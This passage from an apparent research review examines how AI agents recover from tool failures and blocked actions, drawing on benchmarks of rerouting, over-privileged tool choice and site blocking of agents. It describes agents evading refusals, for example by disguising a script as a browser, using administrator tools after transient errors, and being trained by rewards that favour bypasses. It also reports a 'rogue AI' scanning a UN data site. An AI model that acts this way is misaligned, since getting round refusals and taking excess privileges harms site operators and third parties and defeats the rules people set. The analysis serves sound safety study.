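|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

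Training only on successful runs was a poor substitute for training on examples of failure. It raised Gemma's task completion from 23.6% to 57.4%, but the model recovered from just 32.8% of failures. A list of prewritten recovery actions helped even without the training. Gemma reached 76.3% when the agent could choose from this list and a second model checked each call for errors.

The test favours agents that have learned the researchers' remedies. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used for training, simulated the tools in the test and graded the results, with guidelines that specified the expected response to each error. For a 403, that response is to stop and report the missing permission. An agent that did this in the trade example would never look for the official interface, but the test would still count its response as correct.

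### Unfamiliar failures

A model could do well on such a test by memorizing a remedy for each error message, so Vuddanti and colleagues added errors that were not in the lookup list. But the recovery rates they report for these errors match the main results to one decimal place for all four models. Such a close match is very unlikely with a different set of errors, so these figures are not convincing evidence of transfer.

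Their second test is somewhat better evidence. It used another group's tasks, and recovery was only 2 to 6 points lower than on the first. However, both tests used the same simulator and grader.

Sentry's lessons did carry over to new tasks. Ji and colleagues compiled a list of lessons from 50 shopping tasks and then used it unchanged on 50 others, where it raised the average reward from 0.251 to 0.364. Both sets came from the same simulated shop, so the agent met new products but probably similar kinds of failure.

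Woo and colleagues' rules were not written for ToolMaze, and they correctly covered fewer than a third of its open errors. Rules that depend on wording are easy to inspect, but they need updating whenever a service phrases its errors differently. A model that understands an unfamiliar message could handle errors the rules miss, so reasoning might add something here that a list of remedies cannot.

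### Planning a route and carrying it out

An agent may fail to carry out a good plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated planning from execution by giving agents plans based on experts' annotations of 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 nano still completed only 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%.

Much of the trouble came from ordinary navigation. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the addresses it opened directly did not exist. One agent that was supposed to filter jobs by the safety department instead clicked a link to the company's safety practices.

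The action format also made a large difference. When GPT-5 nano had to write out each action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list. It still made bad choices from the list, but the drop shows that some apparent reasoning mistakes come partly from the interface.

The agents completed more tasks when they replanned once after a failure, though Gemini gained little. GPT-5 nano's new plans resembled the experts' plans less than its first ones did, but they were easier to carry out because the model had now seen the site.

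All three models were small, and a stronger model would probably carry out plans better. Lu and colleagues argue that planning has become the main weakness of agents that work through a screen, now that models are better at locating buttons and menus. Żywot and colleagues' experiment also suggests that planning matters, since thinking helped more in the model that planned the work than in those that carried it out. Small models may fail more often when carrying out plans but still benefit more from extra thought when making them.

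### Whether reasoning and these aids overlap

Advice after an error might help a model less when it reasons for longer, because it could work out the same thing unaided, or more, because it could make better use of the advice. Researchers would need to test agents with and without the advice at several levels of reasoning effort to find out. A brief literature search found no study that does this.

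Some results bear on the question indirectly. In *Outcome Monitors*, specific warnings still helped agents that had a large thinking budget. Kraishan's instruction to check every result made little difference, whether thinking was on or off. In PALADIN, removing the lookup lowered the score of AM-Thinking V1, the only reasoning model of the four, by 15 points, and the scores of the others by 21 to 31. AM-Thinking V1 may have lost less because it can work out some remedies for itself, but it also differs from the others in size and training.

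Giving an agent only a place to reason may add little. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) reports that coding agents mostly used a scratchpad to repeat reasoning they would have written anyway. The warnings in *Outcome Monitors* and the lessons in Sentry, by contrast, gave the agent information it might not otherwise have had.

The missing experiment matters because the measured benefit of reasoning could depend on the harness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents recover at these rates:

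| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Bare error message | 40% | 55% |
| Error message with advice | 60% | 62% |

A researcher who used bare error messages would find that high effort adds 15 points, while one whose harness gave advice would find a gain of only 2. The difference between the two gains is

$$(62 - 60) - (55 - 40) = -13$$

A negative value means the advice and the extra effort partly replace each other, and a positive one would mean they work better together. Such an experiment needs to be large because, with independent runs split evenly among the four conditions, detecting a 13-point difference between the gains takes about four times as many runs as detecting a 13-point average effect of effort.

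## Access rules and the dual use of rerouting

An agent that is good at finding other routes can apply that skill to any block, including a deliberate one. In the trade example, an agent that thinks of looking for the statistics office's official interface may also think of disguising its script as a person's browser, since either could return the figures. Security researchers call such a skill dual-use because it serves acceptable and unacceptable ends equally well.

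An agent can be better at recovering from blocked actions without breaking more rules. In *AgentHeal*, GPT-6.1-Sol found more legitimate sources than the average model and broke fewer access rules. Whether an agent respects a refusal seems to depend on something other than its skill at finding alternative routes.

### What a refusal rules out

A refusal should cover the outcome it was meant to prevent, not only the action the agent tried. Suppose a company forbids its agent to give a customer list to a supplier, and its software blocks the agent's email containing the list. If the agent then shares the list with the supplier in a way the software does not check, it has still broken the rule.

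Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, state this as a requirement for the rest of the session. Let $D_t$ be the set of outcomes that the agent has been refused up to step $t$. No later action $a_s$ should produce any of them, whichever route it takes:

$$\text{outcome}(a_s) \notin D_t \quad \text{for every } s > t$$

A fault adds nothing to $D_t$, so after a fault the agent may reach the same outcome by any allowed route.

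Deciding which outcome belongs in the set is the hard part. The sensible reading of the statistics office's 403 is that the office does not want scripts to collect data from its web pages. If the 403 is read very narrowly, it blocks only one request for one page, and a disguised script would count as a new request. A very broad reading would deny the user the figures altogether, so the agent could not use even the interface that the office built for programs.

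| Refusal | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A 403 for scripts on the statistics office's website | Collecting the pages by script, under any name | The official interface, or a download by the user |
| A newspaper's paywall | Reading the newspaper's copy without paying | A subscription, or a free copy that the author has published |
| A permission denial on a salary record | Learning the salary from any of the company's systems | Asking the person who controls the record |
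| A rate limit | Exceeding the limit, including through a second account | Waiting, or asking for a higher limit |

A rule's purpose usually determines its scope. The salary rule protects information, so getting that information by any route defeats its purpose. The statistics office publishes its figures for anyone to use, so its rule is more likely to concern the load on its website or how programs collect the data.

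Only the party that issued a refusal, or someone with authority over that party, can lift it. A user can let an agent exceed a spending limit the user set, but cannot waive the statistics office's rule. A user's instruction to get the figures "whatever it takes" therefore does not permit anything the 403 prohibits.

### When an agent cannot tell a refusal from a fault

Lian and colleagues found that agents switch to another route less often after a refusal than after a fault, but that advice in the error text reduces this difference. In a second study from November 2026, *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues found that an agent can recover from a failure and finish the task but drop a safeguard from the original plan, such as backing up a file before changing it. Neither study isolates the effect of reasoning.

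Often the error text does not settle the matter. Suppose an agent has found a route that would be fine after a fault but would break a refusal, and it does not know which of the two it has met. Let $p$ be the probability that the block is a refusal, $V$ the value of finishing the task and $H$ the harm of breaking the rule. If a result obtained by breaking a rule counts for nothing, the route is worth taking only if

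$$(1-p)V > pH, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{V}{V+H}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that finishing the task saves the user 20 minutes and a violation does harm equivalent to 3 hours of work. The agent should then take the route without asking only if it thinks the chance that the user would refuse is below 20/(20 + 180), or 10%. If the chance is 30%, taking the route would lose 40 minutes on average. Asking the user first, which takes 2 minutes, would save 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12 minutes on average.

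Much of the harm in $H$ falls on the website or on other people. An agent that counts only its user's time would set $H$ close to zero, and under the rule it would then take the route nearly every time. For some refusals, such as those that protect medical records, no amount of saved time would justify the risk, and the agent should not weigh the two at all.

### What benchmarks reward

A benchmark that counts every workaround as a success cannot distinguish a resourceful agent from one that ignores refusals. ToolMaze counts an agent as recovered if it gets around a suspended account or a regional restriction. Lian and colleagues point to a similar rule in Bench2Robust, another 2026 benchmark, where switching to an equivalent tool counts as the correct response to a lasting access error. Switching is appropriate if the first tool's login has expired, but not if an administrator has withdrawn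 the agent's permission.

The scoring matters more if developers train on such tasks. Suppose half of the training tasks contain a fault and half contain a refusal with no permitted alternative, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. An agent that bypasses every block could earn 1 on every task, while one that works around faults but respects refusals would average 0.5. If only a few attempts bypassed a refusal, DeepSeek-R1's training method would reinforce them as strongly as it reinforces rare correct answers to a mathematics problem.

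Rewarding the agent for stopping at every access error, as PALADIN's test roughly does for a 403, doesn't solve the problem either, because some refusals leave a permitted route. A better training set would present the same request with a fault, with a refusal that leaves a permitted alternative, and with a refusal that leaves none. The agent would then have to tell these cases apart to earn the full reward. *AgentHeal* is the closest to this design among the benchmarks described so far.

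### Choosing a tool with more power than the task needs

An agent can also recover by using more authority than the task requires, without breaking any explicit rule. Suppose a call to the statistics office's interface times out, and the user, who works there, has given the agent an administrator's login to the office's database. The agent could use the login to get the figures, but a mistake could alter or delete them.

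*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured this behaviour with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task, five turns and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three are ordinary tools, and the other three do the same job with broader powers, for example by writing directly to a database or skipping an approval step. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error and a second call succeeds, while the more powerful tools always work.

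Let $p(t)$ be the level of privilege that tool $t$ carries, and let $U_i$ be the set of tools that could still complete the task at step $i$ and that the agent has not yet ruled out. Choosing a tool $t_h$ is over-privileged if a less powerful one remains:

$$\exists\, t_\ell \in U_i \quad \text{with} \quad p(t_\ell) < p(t_h)$$

The benchmark counts an ordinary tool as ruled out once the agent has tried it. Six of the eleven models tested made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. Rates ranged from under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B.

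Most of these choices were attempts at recovery. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool 53 times, but only 5 of those choices were immediate, and 35 came after two ordinary tools had failed. The kind of extra power also mattered. Qwen3-8B chose a tool that bypassed safety checks in 87.1% of the scenarios that offered one, but a tool that affected more people or records than necessary in only 37.4%. Agents may find tools that remove an obstacle especially attractive when they have just met one.

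In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They also ran the three smallest models with no errors, which confirmed the role of failure. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors and made an over-privileged choice in 56.6% with them.

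The benchmark's main score misses many avoidable choices. An agent that tries each of the three ordinary tools once and then uses a powerful one does not count as over-privileged, even though any of the three would have worked on a second call. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0% of scenarios by the benchmark's definition, but it eventually used a powerful tool in 87.3%.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would do and to retry at the same level first. The other was a label on each tool that gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. This table shows six of the models, first with neither remedy and then with both:

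| Model | Over-privileged by the benchmark's definition | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% → 16.2% | 70.4% → 63.4% | 6.4% → 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.6% → 0.9% | 62.9% → 51.3% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
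| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

The second column shows that four of these six models still used a powerful tool in 39–63% of scenarios. The first column alone would make the problem look nearly solved.

Privilege labels alone mostly changed the order in which agents tried their tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once before switching to the same powerful one. With labels and the instruction, it retried its first call, and the retry worked. Labels in the same format that showed each tool's response time instead did not reduce over-privileged choices in any model, so the privilege information mattered, not just the extra text.

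Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without help, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. The instruction alone raised completion to 32.0%, and nearly all the additional successes used ordinary tools. A rule that tells an agent what it may still do can therefore help it recover from blocked actions, as well as discourage it from using powerful tools.

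### Whether reasoning about rules improves compliance

Yang and colleagues also trained three Qwen models to choose less powerful tools. They first showed the models worked examples in which the chain of thought compares the tools' powers and asks whether an error is temporary. They then used reinforcement learning with this basic reward:

| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completed the task with ordinary tools | 1 |
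| Used a powerful tool after trying every ordinary one | 0.3 |
| Used a powerful tool too early | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

After training, Qwen3-8B made over-privileged choices in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%. The rate after training was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model of the same size. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the training works better on models that reason explicitly.

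The comparison is only suggestive, because the two 4B models may have started from different rates and their developer trained them differently. Qwen3-4B also writes out its reasoning in the published examples, so the comparison is not between reasoning and no reasoning. The training tasks also shared the benchmark's pattern, in which ordinary tools fail once and then work, so a model could score well by learning to retry without learning anything about authority.

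The published examples show that reasoning can support either bypassing access rules or following them. In one scenario, Qwen3-4B had to correct an article's publication time, but the ordinary tool returned a 503 error, meaning the service was temporarily unavailable. Before training, the model reasoned in its chain of thought that it should use an administrator's override because the override could change any field without the usual workflow. After training, it considered whether the user was likely to have administrator rights, and submitted an ordinary correction request instead.

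General safety training does not reliably supply this consideration. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after other researchers' training in refusing harmful requests:

| Model | Refused harmful requests | Made over-privileged choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

Both models became much better at refusing, but one of them made more over-privileged choices than before. A model that has learned only to detect harmful requests has not learned to check how it carries out a harmless one, such as correcting an article's date.

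Other evidence points to a risk from extra reasoning. GPT-5.6-sol looked up available fixes far more often at higher effort, and a model that searches more thoroughly may also find more forbidden routes. Kraishan found that reasoning models more often changed their next action, which raises a similar concern because the best response to an error in ToolPrivBench is usually to repeat the same call.

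A model that reasons before each action may still break rules it has been given. In *AgentHeal*, listing the access rules reduced one model's violations by only about a quarter. But GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's test shows that a model can reason habitually and still follow rules.

These results suggest that reasoning can help an agent comply if the agent reasons about what is permitted, but may otherwise mainly improve its search for other routes. A direct test would run one model at several effort levels on matched faults and refusals, and record how often it switched route after each. If the model rerouted more at higher effort after faults but not after refusals, it would have become better at recovery, whereas an increase after both would mean only that it had become more persistent.

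### The activity on a UN statistics site

A 2026 case closely resembles the trade example. In *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*, Riley (2026) reports that the engineer Rowan Howard-Jones inferred from public traces that AI agents had targeted UNCTADstat, UN Trade and Development's public data site, more than 16,000 times between April and June. Howard-Jones considered it "highly likely" that OpenAI had run the agents. OpenAI first said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing. According to Arete News' *OpenAI 'rogue AI' incident tests safeguards debated at U.N.* (2026), the UN agency then disclosed that OpenAI had notified it of the activity. The agency attributed the activity to a "rogue AI model" and said that no confidential information was compromised and the service was not disrupted.

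OpenAI has publicly confirmed other cases. In September 2026 it apologized to Australia and named four government agencies that its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

A site can make its data public and still limit how programs collect them, so the agents may have been wrong to keep requesting the UN data. Because the data were public, the requests did less harm, and a permitted way to get the data was more likely to exist.

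### Why more sites block agents

Many ordinary commercial sites now block or restrict AI agents. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, summarizes an October 2026 report by The Verge, a technology news site. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab blocked agents from customers' accounts, citing security. Delta stopped agents from booking flights. Yelp admitted only agents covered by its paid data licensing program, and users reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak. Amazon had already blocked Muse, a personal agent made by Meta.

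Some blocks are accidental. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report from the same month, describes agents that set off checks meant to confirm that visitors are human, even on the site of Walmart, a partner of Meta. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, says that sites block agents for security, to exclude them deliberately, or because they mistake them for scrapers.

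A website can also block agents because of a third party's settings. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, introduced rules in September 2026 that distinguish search engines' crawlers from bots that gather training data or act as agents, according to Lacsina, in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*. Digital Matters' *AI Shopping Agents Are Getting Blocked* (2026) warns charities that Cloudflare's new defaults can stop agents on donation and checkout pages. A charity that is willing to accept donations through agents may therefore be blocking them without having decided to.

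A 403 error may reflect a bank's deliberate policy, a demand for payment or a default setting that nobody at the site has reviewed, and the agent may be unable to tell which. Even if it suspects the block is accidental, it should not evade the check, because it cannot confirm the suspicion. It can look for an official interface or hand the page to the user, who can honestly pass a check meant for humans. If the site charges for access, the agent can report the price and let the user decide whether to pay.

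### Whose permission counts

Developers argue that an agent acts for its user and should be able to do what the user could do. Neely reports that Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by saying that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. A browser is also software that fetches pages on someone's behalf, and nobody expects a shop to approve each customer's choice of browser. Some people, such as blind users who rely on screen readers, depend on software to use websites at all.

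Site operators can argue that a user's permission doesn't replace their own, just as a shop can keep a customer's assistant out of its stockroom. Unlike a browser, an agent can make thousands of requests without supervision, misread a page and buy the wrong item, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a product review. Its developer may also have its own interests in what the agent sees.

Security is the sites' best argument, particularly for banks. A bank that sees a program log in with a customer's password cannot easily tell a helpful agent from a thief, and may have to cover the loss if it guesses wrong. Developers can reply that a total ban leaves customers who want an agent with no safe option, and that some will hand over their passwords anyway. A bank could instead let an agent read a balance but not move money, and let the customer cancel that access at any time. The reply is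 persuasive in the long run, but it does not help a bank that has not built such a system.

Neely suggests that businesses do not want an intermediary that answers their customers' questions, keeps the data and takes a share of the profit. Developers can fairly describe blocking agents as protecting a business model at the customer's expense. But a site that earns its income from advertising or from its own reviews has to fund its content, and agents that take the content without the advertising leave it with less money to do so. Paid licences such as Yelp's are one solution, though large developers can afford them more easily than small ones. Neely leaves open whether the blocks are an opening position in price negotiations or the start of a lasting split between sites that admit agents and sites that do not.

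In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop from a customer's Amazon account. Amazon objected in part that the agent did not identify itself, and Perplexity argued that an agent has the same rights as its user. In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that the agent probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold. Neither interim decision settled what the law requires.

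Even if developers are right about what sites ought to allow, that alone does not justify an agent getting round a block. The user can instead complain, take their business elsewhere or support a change in the law. The site can respond to any of these, but not to a workaround it does not notice.

### How agents could identify themselves

Several proposals would let a site recognize an agent and state its terms. One is Web Bot Auth, which engineers are developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. It relies on a digital signature:

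1. The agent's developer creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request it sends.
3. The site looks up the published key and checks that it matches the signature.
4. The site then applies its own rule for that developer's agents.

Another program can copy an agent's name but cannot produce its signature without the private key. A site could therefore admit one developer's agents and refuse everything else, without guessing a visitor's identity from its behaviour.

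A signature shows who runs the agent, but not whether a particular customer has authorized a purchase or what the site permits. Other proposals address those gaps. According to ClawBeat, Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for communication between agents and businesses. The permission file described earlier would let a site name the interface it prefers agents to use. If the statistics office adopted both a signature check and such a file, its 403 could become a clear message that scripts may not read these pages but registered agents may use the interface, up to a daily limit.

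Honest agents that identify themselves are also easier for sites to block. If sites turn away every agent that identifies itself but miss many that pose as people, developers will have a reason to disguise their agents. The standards are more likely to succeed if identified agents get benefits, such as fewer checks meant to screen out bots or access to an interface that anonymous programs cannot use.
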